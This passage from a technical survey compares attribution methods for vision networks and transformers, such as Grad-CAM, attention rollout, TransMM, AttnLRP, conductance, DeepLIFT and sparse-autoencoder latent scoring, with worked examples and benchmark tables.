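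Ablation-CAM measures the size of a channel's effect more accurately than Grad-CAM. It still gives each channel a single weight for all positions, so it is no better at locating where the channel matters, and patch B still scores zero after the ReLU. Suppose the logit in the example is 2 and the measured drops match the linear estimates of 7 and −5. Dividing by the logit gives weights of 3.5 and −2.5, and patches A, B and C score 8, −6.5 and −5 before the ReLU. The measured drop already reflects how active the channel was, so multiplying by the activation counts the activation twice.

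Nishankar and colleagues apply Grad-CAM to a vision transformer by arranging the final block's patch tokens back into a grid, leaving out the class token, and treating each token dimension as a channel. The pooling argument only weakly supports this use, because the class token takes a different amount from each patch and the gradients therefore differ between positions. A map from one late layer also omits how patches exchanged information in earlier layers. Ali, Raza and colleagues (2026) describe this fault in *FocusViT* as a failure to capture hierarchical semantic information.

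### Attention as the activation

Attention weights look like a natural solution to this problem, since they record how much each token takes from every other token. Abnar and Zuidema's attention rollout (2020) combines them across all layers. It averages the attention matrix of each layer over the heads and mixes it in equal parts with the identity matrix, which stands for the residual connection that carries each token forward unchanged. It then multiplies the matrices together:

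Rₗ = ½ (Aₗ + I) · Rₗ₋₁, starting from R₀ = I.

The class token's row of the final matrix gives the patch scores. For example, if the class token attends to patch A in layer 12, and patch A's token attends to patch B in layer 3, patch B gets some of the credit.

Rollout uses no gradient, so it isn't tied to a particular output and produces the same map for "dog" as for "cat". Attention weights are also never negative, so a patch that counts against the class can score as high as one that supports it. Šula (2026), in *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, adds that the weights record only how tokens mix and leave out what the MLP steps do. The paper also cites two findings on text models. Jain and Wallace found that attention weights correlate only weakly with gradient-based importance and that quite different weights can often yield the same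 prediction. Pruthi and colleagues trained models to assign minimal attention to words they still relied on heavily.

TransMM, published by Chefer, Gur and Wolf in 2021, brings the gradient back. It treats each attention weight as an activation and multiplies it by the gradient of the chosen logit with respect to that weight. It then discards negative products and averages over the heads:

Āₗ = averageₕ( (∇Aₗ ⊙ Aₗ)⁺ )

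Rₗ = Rₗ₋₁ + Āₗ · Rₗ₋₁, starting from R₀ = I.

The symbol ⊙ means entrywise multiplication, and ⁺ keeps only the positive entries. Šula's version has an extra identity matrix inside Āₗ, which counts the residual connection twice. The patch scores again come from the class token's row.

Suppose a model has a single attention layer with one head, and the class token gives 0.2 of its attention to itself, 0.5 to patch A and 0.3 to patch B. Rollout scores the patches 0.25 and 0.15, so A ranks first. Suppose also that the gradient of the "dog" logit is −1 for the weight on A and 2 for the weight on B. Multiplying each weight by its gradient gives −0.5 for A and 0.6 for B. TransMM sets negative products to zero, so it scores A 0 and B 0.6. B now ranks first because attention to A lowers the "dog" logit, even though A receives the most attention.

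Within one layer and one head, each product is a linear estimate of how much the logit would drop if that attention weight were set to zero. The final map can't be read this way, because it leaves out negative evidence and, for a route through two layers, multiplies two such estimates together. The map is a reasonable way to follow influence through the network, but it doesn't estimate how much the logit would drop if the patch were removed.

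An earlier method by the same three researchers, which Šula calls TransLRP, multiplied the attention gradients by relevance scores from a separate backward calculation through every layer. According to Šula, replacing those scores with the raw attention weights gave comparable or better results and made the method much simpler. Rollout and TransMM need ordinary attention matrices. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, rollout works on only one of the seven transformer models because the others restrict attention to windows, mix in convolutions or avoid the usual softmax.

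### Repairing the backward pass

Another group of methods leaves the activations alone and changes how scores travel backwards. Most of them build on layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the logit and divides it among the parts of the layer below, then repeats this down to the image. If zᵢⱼ is what part i contributes to part j (its activation times the connecting weight), the basic rule is

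Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ.

If a part with relevance 4 receives contributions of 6 and −2, the rule assigns them relevances of 6 and −2. The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If a part with relevance 1 receives contributions of 6 and −5.9, they are assigned 60 and −59, because the rule divides by their sum, 0.1. Practical versions add a small constant to this denominator.

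Transformers contain operations that this rule was not designed for. AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) adds a rule for each of the main ones.

The softmax is the function that turns a token's raw attention scores into weights that sum to 1. When all its inputs are zero it still returns equal weights, so some of its output comes from none of the inputs, and dividing everything among them would give them credit for that constant part. Some earlier variants avoided the difficulty by treating the attention weights as constants, but then no relevance reaches the calculations that decided where to look. AttnLRP's rule is

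Rᵢ = xᵢ · (R′ᵢ − sᵢ · Σⱼ R′ⱼ),

where xᵢ is a raw score, sᵢ is the resulting weight and R′ is the relevance that arrives from above. It leaves the constant part unassigned. Working out the derivative of the softmax shows that this is simply input times gradient for that one operation, so a plain gradient method already treats the softmax in the same way. The differences from the plain gradient come from the other rules.

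Attention then multiplies the weights by the tokens' value vectors. Input times gradient credits each factor in a product with the full result, as it did when the activations 2 and 3 scored 6 each. Šula describes the same double counting in relevance propagation, where the two inputs' relevance adds up to twice the correct total. AttnLRP corrects this by giving each factor half the relevance. Without this correction, the excess can build up, since every transformer layer contains such products.

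Normalization causes the opposite problem. A transformer repeatedly rescales its tokens to a fixed spread, and the preceding section showed that the scores just before such a step can sum to almost zero. For example, suppose a token with the values 3 and 4 is divided by its length, 5, and the output is the first resulting value, 0.6. Increasing the first input raises the output directly but also raises the divisor, so the gradients are 0.128 and −0.096. Multiplying them by the inputs gives scores of 0.384 and −0.384, which cancel. AttnLRP passes relevance through the normalization unchanged, as if the divisor were a constant. The scores are then 0.6 and 0, which add up to the output.

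This repair restores completeness, but it ignores the ways in which a part influences the output by changing the scale of the others. Setting the first value to zero lowers the output by 0.6, exactly matching its repaired score. But setting the second value to zero *raises* the output from 0.6 to 1, because the divisor falls to 3. The repaired score for this second value is zero, while the plain gradient estimated its effect of −0.4 as −0.384.

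Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2025), in *LibraGrad*, apply corrections of this kind to the gradient itself. They aim for what they call FullGrad-completeness, which means that the scores of the inputs and biases together add up to the output. The earlier network with a single ReLU and a bias of −1 satisfies it, because its input scores of 6 and −1 add up to 1 more than the output and the bias's score of −1 removes the excess. According to Mehri and colleagues, convolutional networks naturally have this property, while transformers violate it because their gradient flow is unbalanced.

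LibraGrad restores the balance by pruning some backward paths and scaling others, without changing the forward pass. For the product of 2 and 3, cutting the gradient through one factor gives scores of 6 and 0, while halving both gradients gives 3 and 3. Both pairs add up to 6, so either choice satisfies completeness, but the rankings differ.

The GELU activation function in a vision transformer's MLP also affects the scores. GELU multiplies its input by a smooth gate that depends on the same input. For an input of 1, the output is 0.84, but input times gradient gives 1.08 because the gradient also includes the change in the gate. Treating the gate as a constant brings the score back to 0.84.

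AttnLRP is a complete method for producing a map. LibraGrad instead changes the gradients that other methods use, so it can be combined with input times gradient, Grad-CAM or TransMM. *DAVE* (2026) also works on the gradient. It decomposes the transformer's input gradient, computes maps under different transformations, undoes those transformations and averages the maps. It then multiplies the average by the input, as input times gradient does with the raw gradient.

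### A gate made from autoencoder latents

Šula's Feature-Gradient Attribution starts with TransMM and corrects its attention maps using sparse autoencoder latents. He reasons that a patch's gradient combines everything its token represents. The token for a patch showing a dog's eye against grass represents both, and an autoencoder might separate them into one latent for eyes and another for grass texture.

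At a chosen layer, the method feeds each patch token to the autoencoder to get its latent activations f. It also computes g, the gradient of the logit with respect to the token. The autoencoder's decoder matrix D turns latents back into a token, so Dᵀg gives the gradient for each latent. The method multiplies each latent's activation by its gradient and adds the products to get the patch's score s.

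The method then turns the score into a multiplier, or gate. It subtracts the median over all patches and divides by a robust measure of spread (1.4826 times the median distance from the median), which gives a standardized score ŝ. The gate is

w = c^tanh(κŝ),

where c is the largest possible multiplier and κ controls how quickly the gate approaches it. A typical patch has ŝ = 0 and a gate of 1, so nothing changes. With c = 10 and κ = 0.5, a patch one unit of spread above the median has its attention multiplied by 2.9, and a patch one unit below has it divided by 2.9. The gate multiplies the patch's column in TransMM's matrix Ā, the class token keeps a gate of 1, and TransMM continues as usual.

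Šula tested the method on chest X-rays, endoscopy images and ordinary photographs. The X-rays came from COVID-QU-Ex, which contains 33,920 X-rays of patients with COVID-19, with other pneumonia, or with neither. The endoscopy images came from Hyperkvasir and show six anatomical landmarks. For each of these two datasets, he used a ViT-Base that other researchers had fine-tuned. For the photographs, he used 10,000 randomly selected ImageNet images and a CLIP vision transformer with patches of 32 by 32 pixels. He trained the autoencoders for the medical images himself and used those of Joseph and colleagues for CLIP.

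He used three measures of faithfulness, all of which replace patches with the image's average value. Faithfulness correlation replaces random sets of 20 patches and correlates their summed scores with the change in the logit. Pixel flipping replaces patches one by one from the highest score down and measures the area under the curve of the model's prediction, so lower is better. SaCo groups the patches by score, replaces each group separately, and checks whether groups with higher scores have larger effects. It ranges from −1 to 1 and penalizes a wrong order more when the scores are further apart.

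| Dataset | Method | SaCo | Faithfulness correlation | Pixel flipping (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-QU-Ex | TransMM | 0.459 | 0.309 | 93.17 |
| | With gates | 0.507 | 0.442 | 83.06 |
| | With shuffled decoder | 0.434 | 0.319 | 96.66 |
| Hyperkvasir | TransMM | 0.504 | 0.479 | 94.50 |
| | With gates | 0.656 | 0.525 | 92.82 |
| | With shuffled decoder | 0.567 | 0.480 | 95.44 |
| ImageNet | TransMM | 0.250 | 0.314 | 8.83 |
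| | With gates | 0.337 | 0.358 | 8.52 |
| | With shuffled decoder | 0.242 | 0.250 | 9.70 |

Šula reports improvements over plain TransMM of 10.5% to 34.8% for SaCo, 9.7% to 43.0% for faithfulness correlation, and 1.8% to 10.8% for pixel flipping. The percentages make the differences look larger than they are. The 10.5% gain, for example, is 0.048 on a scale from −1 to 1. Scores improved in all nine comparisons, and every improvement except the one in pixel flipping on Hyperkvasir is statistically significant. Pixel flipping depends heavily on the highest-ranked patches, so its smaller gain leads Šula to suspect that the gates mostly reorder patches of moderate importance. If so, they would do little to help a clinician who looks only at the first few regions.

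The gated version also had an advantage, because Šula chose its layers, κ and c separately for each dataset on validation images. The X-ray gates act in layers 2, 3 and 4 and can multiply or divide by up to 50, while the ImageNet gates act in layers 5, 6 and 10 with a limit of 10. On the X-ray validation images, gating the best single layer improved SaCo by about 4%, and gating the best combination of layers improved it by 10%. The test images were separate, so tuning alone doesn't explain the gains, but anyone using a new model should expect to repeat the search.

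What remains in doubt is whether the latents themselves are responsible. Adding up the products over all latents gives

s = Σₖ (Dᵀg)ₖ · fₖ = g · (Df).

Df is the autoencoder's reconstruction of the token (leaving out a constant), so the score is ordinary activation times gradient with the reconstruction in place of the token. *Faithful Attribution in Vision Transformers via Feature-Gradient Gating* (Šula, Lukasiewicz and Menzat, 2026) gives this derivation in the supplement to a shorter workshop version. It compares the score with a baseline called Direct, which needs no autoencoder and scores each patch by g · x, where x is the actual token. The two scores differ only by g · e, where e is the part of x that the reconstruction misses. Two autoencoders with the same reconstruction would produce the same gates, even if one had a clean latent for eyes and the other had only uninterpretable mixtures.

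Šula argues that the meaning of the latents is essential. His main evidence is the shuffled decoder, a control that randomly assigns each latent's direction to another latent and does much worse than the real decoder in most comparisons. (He gives the real decoder's lead on SaCo as 7.3%, 8.9% and 39.3%, but the first two are differences in percentage points, while the third is a relative gain. As relative gains, the first two would be about 17% and 16%.) He describes the control as preserving reconstruction quality, but it can't do so in the score, because the same activations multiplied by the wrong directions no longer add up to the token. The control therefore destroys the activation-times-gradient estimate along with the meaning of the latents, and its poor results are what one would expect if the method's performance depended only on that estimate.

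His other comparisons have a similar weakness. A version that adds up only the latent activations improved SaCo by 2–6% on most layers. A version that adds up only the latent gradients mostly scored at or below TransMM, although on Hyperkvasir it beat the full method on SaCo. The thesis doesn't test an activation-times-gradient score without an autoencoder, which would show whether the autoencoders improve the patch map. The Direct baseline in the workshop version makes that comparison. If it performs about as well as the full method, training the autoencoders adds little to the patch map.

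The latents are more useful for finding out why a particular patch's score rose or fell, which can't be read from the single number g · x. Šula examined the 100 ImageNet images that improved the most. A latent that responds to faces often lowered the scores of patches with people in them when the label was "academic gown". Another, which responds to fur, raised the scores of the relevant patches for a Schipperke but lowered them for a giant panda, whose fur is surely part of the evidence. A latent for feathers and animal skin suppressed patches in 96% of cases, and sometimes removed most of a vulture or a bald eagle from the map. The helpful examples illustrate what the gates can do, but they come from images selected for their improvement, so they can't be used to estimate how often the gates help.

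Even a meaningful latent may point to the wrong patch. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) traced the activation of CLIP latents back to the image and found that the patches that cause a latent to fire are often not the ones where it is active. One latent seemed to stand for an open mouth but depended on eyes and a nose as well. They also found that this mismatch gets worse in later layers, which Šula cites as a possible reason why his gates often worked best in the middle of the network. The gate assigns a token's whole score to the patch at that token's position, so it has the same problem as every other method that scores tokens after the first attention step.

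### What each map costs

The table gives the cost of one map, for one image and one class.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Additional work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 1 | 1 | None |
| Activation times gradient, Grad-CAM, HiResCAM | 1 | 1, as far as the chosen layer | None |
| Ablation-CAM | 1, plus 1 per channel from the chosen layer upwards | 0 | None |
| Attention rollout | 1 | 0 | One matrix product per layer |
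| TransMM | 1 | 1 | One matrix product per layer |
| AttnLRP | 1 | 1, with its own rules | None |
| LibraGrad with a gradient method | 1 | 1, with corrected gradients | That of the method it corrects |
| Feature-Gradient Attribution | 1 | 1 | That of TransMM, plus one autoencoder per gated layer |

Ablation-CAM is the only one of these methods that takes a lot of computation, with 512 additional partial passes for the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. Feature-Gradient Attribution takes little computation per image, but it requires training the autoencoders first, and a version with three gated layers keeps three autoencoders in memory. Replacing image regions directly takes far more computation if the regions are small. Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) note in *Bridging Human and Model Attention* that altering every pixel in turn can take several hours per image, which is why people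 usually replace small squares instead.

Patches are few enough that their effects can be measured directly. *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* (Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) scores them by intervening on the model's internal activations. Izadi and colleagues argue that existing gradient-based and perturbation-based methods often fail to isolate what an individual patch's representation contributes.

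Every gradient method needs a new backward pass for each class, so maps for all 1,000 ImageNet classes take 1,000 backward passes. But each forward pass in Ablation-CAM gives the drop in every logit at once, so the same 513 runs on VGG-16 provide the weights for all 1,000 maps.

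## Methods that score internal units

A unit's score is its activation times its gradient, summed over all positions, as in the earlier table of three patches and two units. The sum has 196 terms for a channel in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 and 197 for an MLP neuron in ViT-Base. A neuron in VGG-16's fully connected layers has a single activation, so its score is a single product.

An attention head requires one more step, because its output for each token is a vector of 64 numbers. If oₜ is the head's output for token t and gₜ is the gradient of the logit with respect to that output, the head's score is

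Σₜ oₜ · gₜ.

Multiplying each of the head's attention weights by its gradient and adding up the products gives the same total, because each output is a sum of the tokens' value vectors weighted by the attention weights. The scores differ only if a method discards negative products before adding, as TransMM does.

*Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) scores heads without a backward pass. It studies why a vision transformer prefers a convex figure to a concave background when completing an image. Each head's score is the difference between two products, found by multiplying what the head adds to the residual stream by the final layer's weights for each of the two answers. This measures only the head's direct contribution. A head in layer 3 that works by passing information to a head in layer 9 may contribute almost nothing directly, whereas the gradient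 includes both direct and indirect effects.

### Highly active units can be irrelevant

Ranking units by activation alone can put a unit that has no effect on the target logit above one that does. Suppose one unit has an activation of 10 and feeds only the "car" logit, while another has an activation of 0.5 and a gradient of 4 for "dog". Under gradient times activation, the first unit scores 0 for "dog" and the second scores 2. Vision transformers contain many activations that cannot affect the target logit. When the logits come from the class token, for example, a last-layer MLP neuron's activations on the patch tokens have no path to any logit, however large they are.

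In *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) compared ranking units by average activation with ranking them by internal influence, their term for a unit's gradient averaged over a chosen set of inputs. They used the 4,096 neurons in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16. For a given class, they kept the neurons with the strongest positive and negative influence, set the rest to zero, and checked how many of the class's images the network still recognized. They then repeated the test with the neurons ranked by average activation.

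| Class | Full network | Neurons chosen by influence | Neurons chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Bonnet | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Park bench | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Sloth bear | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Pelican | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

The numbers are recall, the share of the class's images that the network finds. No network gave the label to an image from another class. Some gain over the full network is unsurprising, because removing neurons that support other classes helps the chosen class win and because Leino and colleagues picked the number of neurons that gave the best recall, so the comparison between the two rankings is more informative. As few as 1% of the neurons could match the full network when ranked by influence, whereas ranking by activation required at least half of them, and activation-ranked selections close to 1% found none of the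 class's images.

### Conductance

Internal influence omits the activation, so it doesn't take into account how far the unit moved from its baseline. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, propose conductance, which starts from integrated gradients at the pixels and measures how much of that attribution flows through a given unit. Let x be the image, x′ a baseline such as a black image, and F the output. The conductance of unit y is

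Cond(y) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) · (∂y/∂xᵢ) dα,

where both derivatives apply at the blended image x′ + α(x − x′). The first derivative describes how the unit affects the output, and the second describes how pixel i affects the unit. Before the sum over pixels, each term gives the part of one pixel's attribution that passes through this unit. A channel's conductance is the sum over its positions. The conductances in one layer add up to F(x) − F(x′), so they satisfy completeness.

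In the same year, Shrikumar and colleagues proved that this formula is equivalent to a simpler one. As α goes from 0 to 1, each pixel changes at the constant rate xᵢ − xᵢ′. By the chain rule, multiplying these rates by ∂y/∂xᵢ and adding over the pixels gives the rate at which the unit itself changes, dy/dα. The pixels then drop out:

Cond(y) = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) · (dy/dα) dα.

This is path integrated gradients, a general form of integrated gradients that allows any path, applied to the hidden layer. The method fades the image in from the baseline in small steps. At each step, it multiplies the unit's gradient by the change in the unit's activation since the last step, and it adds up these products. One backward pass per step covers every unit in the layer. Dhamdhere and colleagues had tested only 100 images because their implementation was too slow. Shrikumar and colleagues call the faster version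 Neuron Integrated Gradients.

The path through the hidden layer is usually curved, even when the path through the pixels is straight. Suppose a single input x rises from 0 to 1, two units compute y₁ = x and y₂ = x², and the output is their product. The conductance is 1/3 for the first unit and 2/3 for the second. A straight path through the hidden layer, from (0, 0) to (1, 1), would give each unit 1/2. Both methods' scores add up to the final output of 1, but only conductance ranks one unit above the other. Activation times gradient at x = 1 gives each unit a score of 1, which matches the drop in output when either unit is removed.

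Conductance can even be nonzero for a unit whose activation is zero on the actual image. If the activation rises from 0 to 1 along the path while the unit's gradient is 3, then falls back to 0 while the gradient is 1, the unit's conductance is 3 − 1 = 2. Setting the unit to zero on the actual image would not change the output, because it is already zero. Conductance measures how much of the output's change passed through the unit as the image faded in, so it should not be read as an estimate of the effect of removing the unit.

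### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*) avoids the many steps of the path. It runs the network on the image and on a reference input, and records how much each activation changes between the two. On the backward pass, its Rescale rule replaces the local slope of each nonlinearity with the nonlinearity's change in output divided by its change in input. A unit's score is its change in activation multiplied by the combined slope from the unit to the logit.

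In the earlier example, a unit had an activation of 2 and the logit dropped by 1.5 before the curve went flat. If a single nonlinearity produces that curve and the reference activation is zero, DeepLIFT uses the slope 1.5/2 = 0.75 and scores the unit 1.5, which is its exact effect on the logit.

The next table compares the measures on three tiny networks adapted from Dhamdhere and colleagues. In each network, the baseline is zero and y is the only unit in its layer, so y's correct score is the whole change in the output.

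| | Saturated: y = 2x, output min(y, 1), x = 1 | Just past a threshold: y = x, output max(y − 1, 0), x = 1.1 | Negative: y = −x, output y, x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in output | 1 | 0.1 | −1 |
| Activation | 2 | 1.1 | −1 |
| Activation times gradient | 0 | 1.1 | −1 |
| Internal influence | 0.5 | 0.09 | 1 |
| Conductance | 1 | 0.1 | −1 |
| DeepLIFT | 1 | 0.1 | −1 |

(The paper prints the first example with max in place of min, and puts the second input just below the threshold, where the gradient is actually zero. The table uses the versions that make its points work.)

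Conductance and DeepLIFT are correct in all three because completeness requires a layer's only unit to receive all the credit. With two units, the methods have to divide it. Suppose the output is the smaller of two activations, 5 and 3, computed as 5 − ReLU(5 − 3). DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives the first unit 0 and the second 3, and so do integrated gradients along a straight path from zero. Yet setting either unit to zero lowers the output by 3. A second DeepLIFT rule, RevealCancel, handles positive and negative contributions separately and gives each unit 1.5, which at least shows that both units matter. DeepLIFT's disadvantage is that its scores depend on how the network carries out the calculation, so they can differ between two networks that compute the same function.

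### Which measure predicts a removal

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared the measures with ablations in GoogLeNet. For each of 100 ImageNet images, they took the ten filters (channels) with the highest conductance, set each one to zero separately, and recorded the drop in the logit. They then did the same with the other measures. The Pearson correlation between score and drop, which measures how closely the two follow a straight line, was 0.92 for activation times gradient, 0.79 for conductance, 0.49 for internal influence and 0.07 for activation. In a text model that rates the sentiment of film reviews, the correlations were 0.99 for activation times gradient, 0.88 for conductance, 0.19 for activation and −0.43 for internal influence.

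They discount the 0.92 as partly an artefact, because removing filters one at a time is much like computing a gradient over a larger step. But that similarity is the reason to use gradient times activation for predicting what removing one filter would do. The test also puts conductance at a disadvantage, because ablation sets a filter to zero, while conductance measures from the filter's activation on a black image, which may not be zero.

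Conductance did much better than internal influence when several filters were removed together. Removing the filters with the highest conductance changed the predicted label after an average of 3.7 filters, out of 5,484, and only 3 of the 100 images needed more than ten. Removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the label on only 5 images. The paper reports no such figure for activation times gradient, so this result doesn't show that conductance is worth its additional computation.

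Shrikumar and colleagues' 2018 test removes the mismatch in baselines. In a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, they took the 10% of a layer's neurons whose activations differed most from their values on a black image, set them to those values, and compared the change in the output with the neurons' total score. Activation difference times gradient and Neuron Integrated Gradients had practically the same average error in both convolutional layers. DeepLIFT with its default settings, which include RevealCancel in the fully connected layers, had an error about 8% lower in the first layer and 43% lower in the second. DeepLIFT took 15 seconds, compared with 14 for activation difference times gradient and 564 for Neuron Integrated Gradients with ten steps, though better batching would narrow the gap. Shrikumar and colleagues warn against expecting activation difference times gradient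 to do as well elsewhere, because it fails on saturated units.

### Scores for autoencoder latents

Sparse autoencoder latents need no new attribution formula, since they only change the parts among which one divides the score. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, a study of language models, write an activation vector x as

x = Σₖ fₖvₖ + b + ε,

where fₖ is the activation of latent k, vₖ is its direction, b is a constant bias, and ε is the error, meaning whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Multiplying both sides by the gradient g of the logit with respect to x gives

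g · x = Σₖ fₖ(vₖ · g) + b · g + ε · g.

A latent's score is therefore its activation times the dot product of its direction with the gradient. Suppose a latent has an activation of 2 and the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the gradient is (1, 0.5). The dot product is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, so the latent scores 2.0. If the bias is (0.2, −0.2) and the error is (0.3, 0.2), the full vector is (1.7, 1.6), and its score is 2.5. The bias accounts for 0.1 of this and the error for 0.4, so a list of top latents that leaves out these two terms omits a fifth of the vector's score.

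Marks and colleagues treat the reconstruction error as a unit and score it too. They add it back to the reconstruction, so the output and gradient match the original model's. In their language model, the errors accounted for 1–15% of the variance of the activations, and removing the residual stream's error terms severely disrupted the model. The first-order scores matched the measured effects well for both latents and errors, except near the input, where the scores were too small. Integrated gradients with ten steps corrected much of this underestimation.

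Evaluations by Joseph and colleagues show how large the error can be in a vision model. The table gives some of their results for the residual stream of a CLIP transformer with 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11. "Loss recovered" is 100% if the model does as well with the reconstruction as with the original activations, and 0% if it does as badly as when the activations are replaced with zeros.

| Tokens and layer | Variance explained | Active latents per token | Loss recovered |
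|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens, layer 11 | 98.4% | 1,405 | 98.0% |
| Patch tokens, layer 10 | 72% | 89 | 98.9% |
| Class token, layer 2 | 96% | 712 | 100.0% |
| Class token, layer 11 | 65% | 386 | 84.2% |
| Class token, layer 11, limited to 64 latents | 84% | 64 | 103.0% |

The standard class-token autoencoder misses 35% of the variance in the last layer, just before the token determines the answer. The autoencoder for all tokens reconstructs much more, but it uses 1,405 active latents for a token of 768 numbers, so a person has more nonzero scores to look through than if they scored the token's own dimensions.

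The variance a reconstruction misses is also a poor guide to how much the error matters. With only 64 latents, the reconstruction misses 16% of the variance, yet the model does slightly better than with the original token. Joseph and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder removes noise. The loss is 6.76 for the intact model and 6.91 with zeros, so the percentages are based on small differences. An error with little variance can still have a large score if it points along the gradient, and checking this for a particular image requires computing ε · g.

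*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating the top latents as a shortlist to check by ablation or patching. These checks matter even more when the scored effect is on the latents of another layer. Some autoencoders keep only the few latents with the highest encoder scores, so a small change can replace one selected latent with another. A gradient computed with the selection held fixed misses such replacements. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), setting one latent to zero changed the next layer's selection in 74–89% of cases, across five pairs of autoencoders.

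### PatchSAE

Many studies of vision autoencoders rank latents by how often they are active, without using gradients. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained PatchSAE, an autoencoder with 49,152 latents, on all 197 tokens from the output of the second-to-last layer of a CLIP vision transformer. For a single image, they rank latents by the number of tokens where each latent's activation exceeds a small threshold. Adding these counts over all images of a class gives a class-level ranking, and adding them over all images gives a dataset-level one.

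Lim and colleagues then tested whether the top latents affect CLIP's classification of ImageNet photographs. Accuracy was 68.25% with the original activations and 64.82% with the full reconstruction, so the autoencoder's reconstruction error lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points. Setting every latent to zero reduced it to 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes. Switching off the latents most often active for a class lowered accuracy sharply, while switching off the same number of random latents, or of those most often active across the dataset, had little effect until the number became large.

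Counting activity can therefore find latents that matter, if the counting is done within a class. A latent that is active on nearly every photograph ranks high across the whole dataset but does little to distinguish a hen from a goose. The reverse experiment, which kept only a class's top latents, is harder to interpret because choosing latents by the correct class also gives the model information about the answer.

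Their second experiment shows what activity counts miss. MaPLe adapts CLIP to a new task by adding trainable tokens to its image and text encoders, without changing the existing weights. On half of the classes in a dataset of flower photographs, it raised accuracy from 56.3% to 88.1%. Yet the most active latents barely changed. On average, 10.81 latents per class were highly active both before and after, and only 0.01 became highly active. Lim and colleagues conclude that the adaptation mostly changes how the same latents map to classes. A ranking by activity would look almost identical for the two models, although the latents' effects on the answer had changed a great deal. A score of fₖ(vₖ · g) could register the change, because the gradient depends on the new mapping. (The satellite images of EuroSAT were an exception, with an average of 4.1 newly active latents per class.)

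### Which patches made a unit fire

The same tools can also show what in the image caused a unit's activation. The unit's activation replaces the logit as the output, and the backward pass runs from there to the image. For an autoencoder latent, this pass starts with the encoder's weights, which determine what activates the latent. The latent's score instead uses the decoder's direction vₖ, which determines how the latent affects later layers.

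Han and colleagues call their version Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE). They trained a separate autoencoder for each layer of a large CLIP transformer, using 500 million image patches. For a given latent, they take its activation at a token as the target and score the input patches with AttnLRP or integrated gradients. One latent, named "Despair", was most active on a patch of background floor. The method gave high scores to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, and the latent fired only when the pills appeared together with a frowning face.

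The maps were tested by inserting patches into a blank image in order of score and measuring how quickly the latent's activation returned. Across the tested layers, patches chosen by attribution restored the activation much faster than patches chosen by where the latent was active. AttnLRP did best, ahead of integrated gradients, plain gradients and KernelSHAP, which estimates each patch's contribution from many partly masked images. Attribution helped a little even for latents that were active in the right place.

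Han and colleagues also inspected the first 100 latents in each layer by hand and counted those whose most active patches didn't match the patches that caused the activation. Few latents before layer 9 had this mismatch, and those that did were active only on the class token. The share peaked at about 14% in layer 22, so even there, most of the inspected latents were active roughly on the patches that caused the activation. The count depends on human judgement, as they acknowledge, so the rise with depth is more reliable than the exact percentage.

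Other studies use maps like these to support the names they give to latents. In *SALVE* (2025), the maps for two latents in a ViT-Base classifier highlight a church and an English springer spaniel, matching the latents' names. *SPARC* (2025) sums the activations of all latents assigned to a concept and uses the total as the target for Grad-CAM and for the method of Chefer and colleagues. It assigns a latent to a category if more than 30% of its 50 most activating images (at least 16) belong to that category, so a map for "dog" may reflect latents that respond mostly to other things.

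### One image, one class, a whole dataset

Leino and colleagues make the set of images an explicit part of the score. Averaging a unit's gradient over one photograph, over all cat photographs or over the entire dataset measures three different things. The score also depends on the chosen output. For a photograph of a sports car, the two most influential channels for "sports car" responded to a wheel and the side of the car. For "sports car" minus "convertible", the top channel responded to the hard roof.

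Rankings averaged over a class work much better for units than for pixels. Leino and colleagues switched off VGG-16's units from the most influential down, first using each image's own ranking and then the average ranking for its class. The output fell almost equally fast with both rankings. The class ranking did much worse with pixels, whose content changes from one photograph to the next, whereas a unit that detects ears can respond wherever the ear is.

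Dhamdhere and colleagues tested class-level scores by using them to choose filters. They took four sets of five ImageNet classes, added up each filter's scores over about 30 images per class, and trained a simple classifier on the activations of the top few filters.

| Method | Accuracy with 5 filters | With 10 | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 46.5% | 48.5% | 60.5% |
| Internal influence | 48.5% | 62.2% | 72.5% |
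| Activation times gradient | 56.9% | 76.0% | 84.4% |
| Conductance | 68.9% | 81.6% | 87.8% |

Conductance leads by 12 percentage points with five filters, but by only 3 with twenty. Each set of classes had about 100 test images, so a lead of 3 points is weak evidence. The top two methods rank in the opposite order in the single-filter ablations on individual images. The results can differ because a filter may distinguish a class well even if removing it would barely change the network's output on any one photograph. A filter that matters on one photograph can also be a poor indicator of its class. For example, one early filter in GoogLeNet had high conductance on photographs with different labels because it responded to glare.

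## Where the linear estimate fails, and what corrects it

Activation times gradient assumes that the output changes linearly between a part's actual activation and its baseline. If the output curves instead, the score can be twice the true effect, or zero for a part that matters. Correcting one error may not help with the other. Almost all measurements of these errors come from language models. Vision transformers have the same kinds of parts, but the errors may not be the same size on images.

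### Curvature

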